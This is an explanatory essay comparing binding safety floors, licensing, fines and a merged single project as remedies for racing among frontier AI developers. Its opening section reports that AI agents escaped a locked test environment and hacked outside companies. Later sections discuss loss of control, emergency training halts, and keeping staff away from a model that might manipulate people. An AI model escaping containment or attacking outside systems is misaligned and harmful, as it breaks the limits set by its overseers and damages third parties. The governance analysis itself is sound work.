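# Binding safety floors for all AI developers compared with a single AI project

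## Why caution costs a developer ground, and three ways to remove the cost

A frontier developer is a company or state body that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability yet reached. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta are examples. Frontier developers compete for customers, researchers and computing power, and they also have to make their models safe, which takes money and time. A developer that spends more on safety than its rivals may fall behind, so each has a reason to spend less than it would if it had no rivals.

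Proposals to keep cautious developers from falling behind their competitors fall into three groups. A floor is a legally binding minimum safety standard that every covered developer must meet. Consolidation merges competing frontier developers into one project, national or international. A mutual commitment is a promise of restraint that developers make to one another and that is not legally binding. Much of the debate is about whether a floor could make several separate developers as cautious as a single project would be.

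The developers' own staff describe the problem similarly. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the United States government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary. Fortune (2026) lists among the signatories Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the signatories hold that "intense competitive pressure" keeps any company from slowing down alone. This is only testimony, and the signatories' employers have an obvious interest in the claim that they cannot act alone. Axios also reports that OpenAI paused its model training that summer, after its agents escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies.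 So a developer can exercise some caution alone, though it is harder to say how much and for how long.

### What caution costs

The alignment tax is the extra cost, delay or lost performance of making an AI system reliably do what its developers intend. Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* divides it into three parts and gives rough figures for them. The performance tax is the ability a model loses, which can be measured as the extra computing power needed to recover it. If a developer must generate two answers and keep the better one to match an unaligned model, the tax is 100%. The development tax is the staff time, computing power and human feedback that alignment requires. For InstructGPT, an early model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, Leike guesses that this was 5 to 20% of what its predecessor GPT-3 cost to develop. The time-to-deployment tax is the delay alignment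 adds before release, which was about nine months for GPT-3 and about three for the models that followed, once OpenAI could reuse its data and code. These figures come from an early generation of models, and Leike warns against assuming the savings will continue, because more capable models will at some point need different techniques.

A developer loses ground by bearing the alignment tax only when its rivals do not bear it. This loss is the penalty for caution. Leike thinks even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive where customers can easily switch suppliers. His example is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safeguards than its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and saw less use. He grants that the products also differed in other ways. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that his company, Anthropic, has at many points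 given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI policy, answers in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic does this only sometimes.

Some alignment work makes a model more appealing to users. In human evaluations on prompts from OpenAI's users, people preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter base GPT-3, because a model trained to be helpful is easier to use. Amodei describes a "race to the top", in which job candidates pick the company with the better safety practices and its competitors then copy those practices. Caution therefore puts a developer at a disadvantage mainly when it involves work that customers cannot see or would rather do without, such as refusals, delays, and tests for rare disasters whose victims may never have bought the product.

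EA Forum's *alignment tax* summarises two responses to the tax that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, distinguishes. Researchers can try to reduce it, or people can find ways to help groups bear it, for instance through coordination. Floors, mergers and promises are all attempts at the second.

### A game with two developers

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes a race to the bottom on safety as a collective action problem. All the companies would be better off if they all kept up an acceptable level of safety work, yet each expects to do better by falling short of it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; republished 2016) reaches a similar result with a mathematical model in which teams race to build the first powerful AI and each cuts its precautions as the others cut theirs.

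A small example shows the mechanism. Two developers, A and B, each choose once between Careful, which means accepting the alignment tax, and Fast, which means skipping it. The payoffs are invented and in arbitrary units. Each is a developer's expected gain, after subtracting its own share of the damage if something goes wrong. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B is Careful | B is Fast |
|---|---|---|
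| **A is Careful** | 35, 35 | −8, 62 |
| **A is Fast** | 62, −8 | 20, 20 |

In this table, if B is Careful, A gets 35 by being Careful too and 62 by being Fast, since it takes most of the market from a slower rival. If B is Fast, A gets −8 by being Careful, because it pays the tax and loses customers, and 20 by being Fast. A therefore does better by being Fast whatever B does. The gain is 27 if B is Careful, which is the temptation to break ranks, and 28 if B is Fast, which is the penalty for caution. B faces the same payoffs, so both go Fast and get 20 each, although both would prefer the 35 they would each get if both were Careful.

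Trust alone does not make caution the better choice here. Askell and colleagues state the condition for cooperating in terms of *p*, the probability that one developer assigns to the other's being careful. With these payoffs, the expected payoff is 35*p* − 8(1 − *p*) for Careful and 62*p* + 20(1 − *p*) for Fast. Fast is better by 28 − *p*, which is positive for every value of *p*. Even a developer certain that its rival will be careful gives up 27 by being careful too.

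The result depends on the size of the prize for getting ahead, which Askell and colleagues concede may be small. Companies that enter a market late can learn from the leader and copy its research, and in many industries that has been worth more than being first. If the 62 is changed to 30, Careful becomes the better reply to Careful (35 against 30), while Fast remains the better reply to Fast. A developer should then be careful if it is more than about 85% confident that its rival will be (*p* above 28/33), and a believable promise from the rival might be enough.

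Repetition also makes cooperation easier, because a developer that cheats can expect its rivals to retaliate later. But Askell and colleagues note that very rapid progress would make the race more like a game played once. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that progress has become drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps to build the next generation of AI. If he is right, the one-shot table describes the race better than it used to.

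### The remedies in the same table

If a legal floor requires both developers to choose Careful, only the top left cell remains, and each gets 35, which is 15 more than in the race. This is one reason a company might ask for a rule that binds itself. Askell and colleagues point to the pharmaceutical industry, where getting to market early is also valuable but companies do not race to the bottom on product safety. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market forces have together raised the minimum standard of safety. AI developers have faced less of this pressure. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated frameworks for managing frontier risks in 2025, but it finds that most such measures are still voluntary and that only a few jurisdictions have begun to make some of them legal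 requirements.

A floor can work through penalties or through a licence. Penalties leave developers free to choose Fast but lower its expected payoff. The expected penalty has to exceed 28 for Careful to be the better choice whatever the rival does, so a regulator that catches half of all violations must set the fine above 56. A company's ability to pay limits how large the fine can be. A licence is permission that a developer must hold before it trains or releases a model, and that a regulator can refuse or withdraw. Where it works, it removes the Fast option before anyone has earned the 62. It is also harder to administer, because the regulator must judge the developer's care in advance instead of punishing a proven lapse. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* (2026), Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for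 governments to have the power to step in when a company deploys a seriously risky system, which comes close to a licence for release.

If A and B merge, the owner of the single project receives the sum of both payoffs in each cell, which is 70 if both halves are careful, 54 if only one is, and 40 if neither is. The owner chooses Careful for both halves without any law, because there is no rival left to outrun. The floor imposes the same choice and produces the same total.

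But the two remedies lead to different choices once part of the harm falls on outsiders. Suppose each developer got 40 from racing because the public bore most of the damage. The merged project would then also go Fast, since 80 is more than 70, while a floor would still hold both developers to Careful. Consolidation removes the pressure from rivals but does not make the owner care about people who are neither its customers nor its shareholders. Askell and colleagues think a company sure of having no competitors would probably have somewhat weaker market incentives to be responsible, though it would still have some.

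A promise doesn't change the payoffs in the table. If A and B agree to be Careful, the 62 still gives each a reason to break the agreement. The promise holds only if a developer that breaks it would lose more than 27 against a rival that keeps its word, or more than 28 against one that doesn't. That loss could come from a damaged reputation, departing staff or retaliation. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists commitments companies might make to each other, from joint safety testing to an agreement to pause development when a model crosses a safety threshold. He adds that fear of antitrust law, which forbids competitors to collude, may deter companies from making such agreements.

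Developers could also change the payoffs by pledging to donate a large share of any extremely large profits, which would narrow the gap between winning and losing. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, study a pledge that takes effect only once every competitor has signed. In the table, a pledge to give away 30 of the 62 would leave a lone fast developer with 32, less than the 35 it gets by staying careful. It would not give two developers who are already racing a reason to slow down, since either one would still drop from 20 to −8 by becoming careful alone.

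### Rules on effort and rules on speed

A law that requires AI developers to be careful must distinguish safety effort from speed. A safety-effort rule sets a minimum for what developers do for safety, such as running tests, undergoing audits or devoting a share of computing power to it. A speed rule limits how fast capabilities advance, for example by capping the computing power a developer may use for capability research. A developer can comply fully with a safety-effort rule and still advance capabilities as fast as its remaining resources allow.

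Amodei's outline for legislation, published in November 2026, contains both kinds of rule. Its safety-effort rules require risk assessment, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators (outside inspectors with an employee's access). Its speed rules are a general pacing of the frontier and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. In September he wrote that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones, but that an extra year or two had since become worth having.

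The distinction matters because a single merged project, with no rival close behind, could both test for longer and release later. A law that copies only the testing would leave out the later release.

### What it would take to do as well as a single project

A binding safety floor does as well as a single project if it secures the same care at the same cost and covers every developer. Each of these conditions can fail separately, and the table gives some idea of the consequences.

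The same care means that the rule makes developers do what they would do in the top left cell, rather than only appear to do it. If a developer can pass every required test while skipping the work the tests are meant to check, it gets the 62 with no violations on record.

Under a binding safety floor, two developers need two sets of audits and two safety teams, which may repeat each other's work. If compliance costs each of them 5 more than careful work would cost a single project, they end with 30 each. Their total of 60 is less than the project's 70 but still well above the combined 40 they get by racing. The extra cost would have to reach 15 each before the developers were no better off than in the race, and even then the public might well prefer the floor.

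A developer left outside the rule does more harm. The developers bound by the rule then face a fast rival and are stuck at −8, because the law forbids them to speed up in response, which would bring them 20. Consolidation has the same problem, since a national project with a foreign competitor sits in the same row of the table, but the project remains free to abandon its caution and speed up. That freedom is an advantage only if one fears the rival more than the race.

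The comparison therefore depends on several questions that no payoff table can settle. The first is whether a regulator can specify what careful alignment work consists of and check that a developer has done it. If so, the next is how much rivals would gain by racing above the floor, that is, by competing on whatever the rule leaves free. Another is how long a good floor would stay good, since a rule that fits this year's models may not fit next year's, and companies that dislike it can lobby against it. The last is how much leakage there would be, meaning the movement of a regulated activity to developers the rule doesn't bind. That depends on how many developers can work near the frontier from places the rule doesn't cover.

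## The case for one binding floor under every developer

Caution puts a developer at a competitive disadvantage only when its rivals are less cautious. If the law makes every developer test its models for three months, each still pays for the testing, but none falls behind another because of it.

A law also binds the developer that cares least about safety, while a pledge binds only those who sign it, and the companies most inclined to sign would often have been careful anyway. Anthropic published its safety framework in September 2023. Meta took another 17 months to publish one, and no law at the time would have stopped it from taking longer. Raising the standards of the least careful developer does more good than raising those of the most careful one, because the least careful developer puts pressure on all the others.

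A floor also leaves several developers in business, so customers and governments can turn to another supplier, staff can leave for a competitor, and a regulator can compare companies' test results. Whoever runs a merged project, by contrast, controls the most capable AI in the country, or perhaps the world. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei worries that AI will soon be too capable to be "fully entrusted to either governments or companies", and wants checks on both. A floor does give a government agency considerable power to stop models, but less power than it would have if it owned them.

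If this argument is right, a binding safety floor provides much of the caution of a single project without putting one owner in charge. Its weakest part is the assumption that a burden imposed on every developer leaves their ranking unchanged.

### Equal rules, unequal costs

If the required tests and audits cost each developer $50 million a year, they would take 10% of revenue at a company earning $500 million but 0.25% at one earning $20 billion. Most proposals deal with this by covering only large companies. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) suggest covering developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. This would spare startups and reduce the pressure towards market concentration.

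The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte, uses tiers instead. A "large" developer has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the past three years. A "very large" one has had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. Only the very large ones must retain a licensed outside body to assess their safety work continuously. Tiers create their own inequality, because a developer just below a line pays less to comply than a competitor just above it. If a company below the line can train a model near the frontier, the floor fails to cover a developer that it should.

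The burden of a rule also depends on a developer's business model and finances. A company that runs its model on its own servers can obey an order to withdraw it by shutting off access. A company that releases open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, can't withdraw the copies others have already downloaded. A rule that requires models to be withdrawable could therefore prevent that company from releasing open-weight models at all. Delaying two companies' releases by the same amount of time leaves the gap between their release dates unchanged, but it does more damage to the company with less cash.

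A developer that already runs the required tests spends the least to comply with a binding floor. Anthropic is roughly in that position under its own proposal, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted accusations that the company wants strict rules to lock in its dominance.

Suppose that in the two-developer game, A and B each have a payoff of 35, and compliance takes 5 from A and 20 from B. A ends with 30 and B with 15, which is less than the 20 that B got from racing, so B has good reason to oppose the law. But once the law is in force, B still gains nothing by being less careful than it requires, provided that the regulator can enforce it. The argument for a floor therefore holds even if the ranking changes, as long as no developer can improve its position by cutting safety work below the minimum.

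Unequal compliance costs are a stronger reason to doubt that power stays dispersed. If they drive out the smaller developers, a floor will slowly cause some of the concentration that a merger causes immediately.

### What the developers and others propose

Until Amodei published *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026, Anthropic had mostly supported transparency laws, which require developers to disclose their safety procedures and report incidents. Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so stricter laws would probably have required useless work and missed the main dangers. He thinks the risks are now clear enough, and cites the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as the best example.

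His model is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American agency that certifies aircraft. A qualified third party would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four risks:

- cyberattacks
- biological weapons
- loss of human control over AI systems
- automated research that could accelerate the other three

The government could block or reverse a release if the assessment showed an unacceptable risk of one of these kinds. Developers would also have to guard their models against theft, test their own defences and report safety incidents promptly. Amodei adds that more aggressive measures may become necessary, perhaps soon, if the most powerful systems come to resemble nuclear materials more than aeroplanes.

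Anthropic (2026) published a more detailed framework alongside the essay. It covers developers that train models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Each would have to engage an independent evaluator, who would see the unredacted risk reports, work with the most capable models and publish an opinion.

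The framework is more tentative about blocking releases than the essay is. It offers several options and says policymakers could begin with a lighter version. Under one option, the agency may act only in specified cases, such as when a report is missing, an evaluator lacked enough access, or the developer or its evaluator finds a significant catastrophic risk. The agency might also have to win in court before it could impose anything.

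OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published eight days earlier, also calls for a compulsory evaluation before the most capable models go on sale. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the Commerce Department, would evaluate the models and recommend safeguards, and the developer would publish the findings and its response to them. But the developer would still decide whether to release the model, and if CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty.

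The Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) treats the power to block as the main difference between the two companies' plans. In the game, a developer can still choose Fast under OpenAI's version but would get some bad publicity, while Anthropic's version can remove that option. OpenAI's plan would also keep developers liable for severe harms, and bad publicity may be enough to deter a company that depends on cautious customers. But publicity is likely to matter least to the developer the floor is meant to restrain, one that expects to gain a great deal by going ahead.

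OpenAI has a practical reason for its restraint. CAISI does not yet have the staff or equipment to examine every frontier model, and OpenAI wants CAISI's duties to grow only as its resources do. Anthropic also concedes that there is no mature network of independent evaluators. A regulator that could block models but had too few competent examiners would either delay everything or approve models it did not understand.

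Writing a year earlier, Ball and Ramakrishnan were mainly concerned with whom the rule should cover. They would regulate large developers as organisations, because the computing power used to train a model is a poor guide to its danger. Their example is OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many frontier models at coding but almost certainly fell below the threshold in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. A rule for the whole company also covers practices that are not properties of any model, such as vetting staff and protecting valuable algorithms from spies.

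They take no position on how strict the rule should be. They list options ranging from simple disclosure to a regime like the one for nuclear power plants, with operating licences and continuous inspection. They address the objection that a company could split its spending among subsidiaries, replying that banking and labour law already have ways to treat related firms as one, and that the trick would be obvious with so few frontier developers. They admit to having no very good answer for dangerous models from companies well behind the frontier.

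The floors that American states have enacted are lower than most of these. *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, finds that the most demanding state bills failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. A floor at that level requires little change from careful developers, but it still stops careless ones from falling below what the rest already do.

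### How a licence works

A licensing system needs a rule for when developers must apply. The trigger can be an amount of computing power, a level of spending or a dangerous ability that appears in early tests. The agency has to decide on a licence to train before the main training run, when nobody can yet test the finished model, so it must judge the developer's plans and security. It decides on a licence to release later, when it can use tests of the model itself.

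The developer then runs the required tests and gives an outside evaluator access to the model, preferably including a version without its safeguards, since a thief or a skilled user might get around them. The evaluator reports to the agency, which can grant the licence, refuse it or attach conditions. For instance, it might allow sales only to vetted laboratories until the model's filters on biological questions improve. The agency must explain a refusal so that the developer can fix the problem and reapply, or appeal to a court. If an accident or new research later undermines the original finding, the agency can withdraw the licence, and the developer must restrict the model or shut it off.

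A licence differs from other rules mainly in what a developer may do before anyone has decided. Under a licence, the developer must wait. Under OpenAI's plan, it may release the model once the deadline has passed, and under the FRONTIER Act, it may release the model unless the Secretary of Commerce finds that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could then suspend the model for up to 45 days on a preliminary judgement, and afterwards for renewable 90-day periods on a full finding. These orders could cover training and internal use as well as release, and would normally extend to models trained largely on the suspended model's outputs.

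That would be a powerful brake, but the government would have to notice the danger in time to use it. The U.S. House bill also makes large developers file a yearly statement before they may develop or run a frontier model. The statement only identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, though the requirement to file it resembles a licence.

### Private regulators under a government licence

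Governments may lack the skill to examine frontier models themselves. Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose in *Regulatory Markets* that governments license private regulators to do it. They argue that under existing approaches, legislatures cannot turn their aims into technical requirements fast enough, and that when industry bodies write the standards instead, unelected people decide questions of value, such as how much risk to accept in exchange for progress.

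In a regulatory market, the government chooses an outcome, such as an acceptably low rate of accidents, and licenses private regulators that show their methods achieve it. Developers must buy the services of a licensed regulator, which can set requirements, monitor compliance and punish violations. The government audits the regulators against that outcome.

Hadfield and Clark expect competition to give these firms a reason to invent better methods. A firm that regulates banks, for example, might build software that continuously samples their transactions and checks their AI systems. One firm could also hold licences from several countries and check a developer against each country's rules. Clark works at Anthropic, which would be one of these firms' customers. Amodei lists regulatory markets as an alternative to a government testing agency.

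However, developers that can choose their regulator have a reason to pick a lenient one, and regulators may be lenient to win customers. The race to the bottom could then move from developers to regulators. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects to this arrangement and proposes compulsory liability insurance, so that insurers would risk their own capital on their assessments. Anthropic calls the problem "evaluator shopping" and suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random. Random assignment addresses the problem most directly because it removes the developer's choice, but it also removes much of the competition that is supposed to make private regulators inventive.

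Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department must revoke a regulator's licence if models the regulator approved turn out to fall short, unless the regulator had identified the fault and recommended an adequate remedy. The bill also protects licensed regulators from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so it relies mostly on the threat of losing the licence. In *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, Hadfield and Freedman themselves hold that private governance cannot replace governments in some tasks. In a regulatory market, those tasks include choosing the outcomes that regulators must achieve and removing regulators that fail to achieve them.

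### When a fine is large enough

As in the two-developer game, a fine deters only when the expected penalty exceeds the gain from cheating:

*p* × *F* > *G*,

where *p* is the probability that the regulator detects and punishes the violation, *F* is the fine and *G* is the gain.

Article 101 of the European Union's AI Act caps fines on developers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide annual revenue or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The fixed sum applies only to companies with revenue below 500 million euros. In the United States, a June 2026 House draft by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would set civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). It would cover frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

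Suppose a developer releases its model three months early by skipping required testing. The model adds 20% to its revenue, and half of the added revenue is profit. The gain is then 0.20 × 0.25 × 0.50, or 2.5% of annual revenue. The table compares this gain with the largest possible fines, in millions, treating a euro as equal to a dollar and assuming a single violation that lasts 90 days.

| Annual turnover | Gain from cheating | EU maximum | Detection must exceed | House draft maximum | Detection must exceed |
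|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 12.5 | 15 | 83% | 90 | 14% |
| 5,000 | 125 | 150 | 83% | 90 | cannot deter |
| 20,000 | 500 | 600 | 83% | 90 | cannot deter |

The European fine grows with the company, so the required chance of detection is the same for all three companies, and it is very high for an offence as easy to hide as careless testing. The American fine is severe for a company near the draft's revenue threshold but weak for the largest developers. The fine for a single violation stops deterring companies at a turnover of about $3.6 billion. A longer violation makes no difference, since the $20 billion company gains about $5.5 million a day and pays $1 million a day. To deter that company, the regulator would have to prove six violations at once and catch it 93% of the time.

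These results depend heavily on the assumed gain. If the new model added only 5% to revenue, the European fine would deter if the detection rate were at least about 21%. A company that is caught can also face a court order, lawsuits and lost customers, which add to *F*. But regulators do not always impose the maximum, and an early model may be worth far more than a quarter's extra sales if it helps the company build the next one. Anthropic wants penalties that rise with global revenue and with repeated violations, but does not give a percentage.

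### When only a licence deters

Fines fail to deter a company when the fine needed is more than it can pay. If the regulator catches one violation in five, the fine must exceed five times the gain, or 12.5% of turnover in the example. A fine that high is conceivable, but one large enough to deter a company that expects cheating to win it a lasting lead worth several years' revenue is not. A fine also cannot undo a disaster, and a company that causes one may be bankrupt before the case reaches court. Similarly, punishing the developer of an open-weight model does not retrieve the copies.

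A licence strengthens deterrence by replacing an offence that is hard to detect with an easier one. Outsiders may struggle to establish whether a company tested its model carefully, but they can easily see whether it is selling a model without permission, so the chance of detection, *p*, is close to 1. The penalties for defying a ban can also be much higher. The FRONTIER Act sets fines of up to $10 million per violation per day for breaching a suspension order, and up to ten years in prison for wilful breaches. For the $20 billion company in the example, $10 million a day is enough if the chance of detection is above 55%. Executives also risk prison personally, however rich their company is.

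A binding floor works best for public releases. A developer can use an unlicensed model privately to speed up its own research, and outsiders may not know. Amodei wants tests for automated research, but the power he describes applies to deployment. To deter private use, the law would have to cover training or internal use as well, and inspectors would need enough access to detect it.

A licence also depends on the tests behind it. If a careless developer can pass them, it receives official permission to do what the law was meant to prevent, and enforcement again depends on the chance that somebody discovers the carelessness. Fines are enough when the damage is limited, the evidence comes to light afterwards and the company can pay, and they don't make developers wait for approval. None of these conditions is likely to hold for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, so regulators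 need the power to refuse a licence in such cases.

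## The case for merging developers into a single project

A regulator that wants to refuse a licence needs reasons that will survive an appeal, but the head of a merged project can stop a training run because she is worried, before anyone has worked out what is wrong with it. She also does not have to define careful work in terms that an outside inspector could check. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) base part of their case for a single world laboratory on this ability to stop a run early. They argue that a system may improve so quickly during training that an audit of the finished model would come too late, and that stopping it earlier takes constant oversight by people who can abort the run.

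A merged project also has no domestic competitor to beat when it chooses a release date. In September 2026, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI released a more powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, the same month. *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper that also recommends MAGIC, argues that a world laboratory could study how to control powerful AI without racing anyone, because a global cap on computing power would hold everyone else back.

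Merging would also put safety researchers who now work for competitors on one staff, with access to the same models and to each other's unpublished results. How much they would share is less clear, because Hausenloy and colleagues want their proposed laboratory to be among the most secure facilities on Earth, with scientists working in separate compartments. They concede that centralising safety research could slow it down, since a variety of groups would probably make faster progress, and they suggest a network of fewer than ten coordinated labs as a compromise.

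A merger ends competition only among the developers that join it. A national project that combined OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta would end the race among the main American developers but not the race with China. A partnership between the United States and its allies would also leave China as a rival. Only a project that included China, or a treaty that bound it, could end both races.

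### Halting a project from the inside

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how a halt might work in a project run by the American government. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work.) Any technical employee who suspected an extreme and imminent danger could stop the training run through one designated person. That person would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The employee might then have an hour to justify the halt to internal compliance and risk teams. A longer pause would need approval from more senior people, and a board of technical experts would make the final decision.

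The same board would vote at fixed checkpoints, for example before training began and before staff used the model for their own research. Work could continue only if a supermajority accepted the technical team's evidence that it was safe.

Hastings-Woodhouse compares the emergency halt to the cord that any worker in a Toyota factory can pull to stop the production line. Most such alarms will presumably be false, and each one sets a company back against close competitors. A safety floor does little about this, because the law can require only the halts that its drafters foresaw, so a developer that stops on a hunch still loses time to rivals whose staff didn't share it. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that Anthropic's safety policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it. A merged government project has a real advantage over a floor here, because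 it could set one list of thresholds for pausing without worrying about being outpaced, at least by American companies.

Merging developers does not make it easier to tell whether a model is safe. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that nobody can yet make a complete safety case for systems much more advanced than today's, and concludes that the project would probably have to pause. She also warns that when tests are inconclusive, the project may be tempted to accept some risk of catastrophe out of fear of foreign adversaries. A national project could therefore be reluctant to order the halts it was created to order.

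### How the number of developers affects the risk

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), a working paper of the National Bureau of Economic Research, models the case for fewer developers mathematically. In the model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first. Safety lowers the chance of a catastrophe, called doom, but delays AGI's arrival. The model assumes that firms see enormous value in being first and that unsafe AGI might end in catastrophe, according to a summary by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the authors work. Doom would hurt every firm, including those that did not cause it.

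If the same total industry resources are split among more firms, each firm devotes a larger fraction of its share to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom.

A simpler example with invented numbers shows why this might happen. Suppose the industry spends 100 units on speed and 100 on safety, and each developer's chance of being first equals its share of the spending on speed. With two developers, each spends 50 units on speed and has a 50% chance of being first. If one of them moves another unit from safety to speed, its chance rises by about 0.5 percentage points. With ten developers, each spends 10 units on speed and has a 10% chance, and moving one unit adds about 0.9 points. A single developer is certain to be first, so it can't improve its chance by moving units from safety to speed.

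The unit is a larger part of a small developer's safety budget, but a small developer is also less likely to be the one that builds AGI. If the danger depends on the fraction of its budget that the winner spends on safety, these effects cancel out, so the expected harm from moving the unit is about the same in both cases, while the private gain nearly doubles.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical number of firms, above which firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it if all goes well, but there is a 30% chance of doom, in which every firm loses 400. A lone developer would do better not to build it, since its expected payoff would be 70 − 120, or −50. But if a developer has four equally fast rivals that will build AGI anyway, it can expect to lose 120 by staying out and only 106 by joining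 the race, because joining gives it a one-in-five chance of winning the 70.

Merging developers into a single project could affect whether AGI is built at all, which a minimum standard for safety effort does not settle. Such a standard makes each developer take more care but still leaves it better off racing than abstaining. A single project could decline to build AGI, provided that it had no rivals anywhere. An American project that expected China to continue would face the same choice as a developer with four rivals.

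The paper presents mergers as one of several measures that can help in some circumstances. The others are limits on resources, credible commitments and a cautious public project. In the paper's model, a government project that puts safety first makes private competitors more careful, so it does not need to absorb them. Bueno de Mesquita adds that firms may support industry-wide rules that bind them too, as in the two-developer game.

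Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes doom less likely once AGI arrives if the number of firms is below the critical number, but more likely if it is above. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. So a cap on computing power might help in a crowded industry but backfire after a merger.

All this is theory rather than evidence about how AI companies spend their money. It treats speed and safety as competing uses of the same resources, but the training that made InstructGPT better behaved also made it more popular with users. Other models of the race give different results. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes one by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms face a common risk of disaster and keep racing indefinitely if that risk is low, but not if it is high. The theory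 also assumes a fixed pool of resources, whereas a government that took over AI development might spend much more on it than the companies did.

### Who would join, and who would control the models

Proposals for a single project differ widely in who could join. Hastings-Woodhouse considers a purely American project, though she takes no position on whether it should exist. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) explores a partnership between the US government, its democratic allies and the leading Western companies. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill, proposes an "Intelsat for AGI", modelled on the organisation that countries founded to own a global satellite network. MAGIC would be open to every country.

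| Design | Members | Who makes the decisions | Where the models would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government project (Hastings-Woodhouse) | United States | A board with authority from Congress; the President can also halt training | American data centres cut off from outside networks |
| Allied partnership (Belfield) | United States, democratic allies, companies | Mainly the US government, after notifying or consulting the others | American data centres under US security agencies |
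| Intelsat for AGI (MacAskill) | Nine founding countries; others can buy in | The United States on most matters; a wider majority on major ones | Data centres in the founding countries, half of them in the United States |
| MAGIC (Hausenloy and colleagues) | Any country that signs the treaty | An international consortium | One isolated facility in a neutral place, such as Singapore |

People often call such a project a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory. European countries built CERN together because accelerators had become too expensive for the smaller ones to build alone. Belfield thinks the same reasoning applies to AI, since he expects a frontier training run to cost between $10 billion and $100 billion within a decade. But frontier AI has far more military use than CERN's research, and he considers a joint project between the United States and China neither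 feasible nor desirable. He prefers to compare a single AI project to the F-35 fighter programme, which the United States leads and its allies help to pay for, though he admits that the programme is notorious for delays and overspending.

Under Belfield's plan, allies could raise objections or leave, but they would probably have no vote. MacAskill's plan would give more power to its nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to settle ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights (its trained parameters), would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States would therefore need the support of at least five of the other eight founders, and any four founders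 could block a major decision.

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recommends Intelsat as a model over CERN and the Manhattan Project because people are likely to use AGI mainly for commercial purposes, rather than scientific or military ones.

MAGIC would place the strictest limits on outside developers. Its members would ban training runs above about 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations outside the consortium. Cloud-computing companies would enforce the ban, and export controls on chips would support it. According to Belfield, training GPT-4, which was already on the market, had taken about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or 20 times the limit. Hausenloy and colleagues do not discuss whether such a ban is politically feasible.

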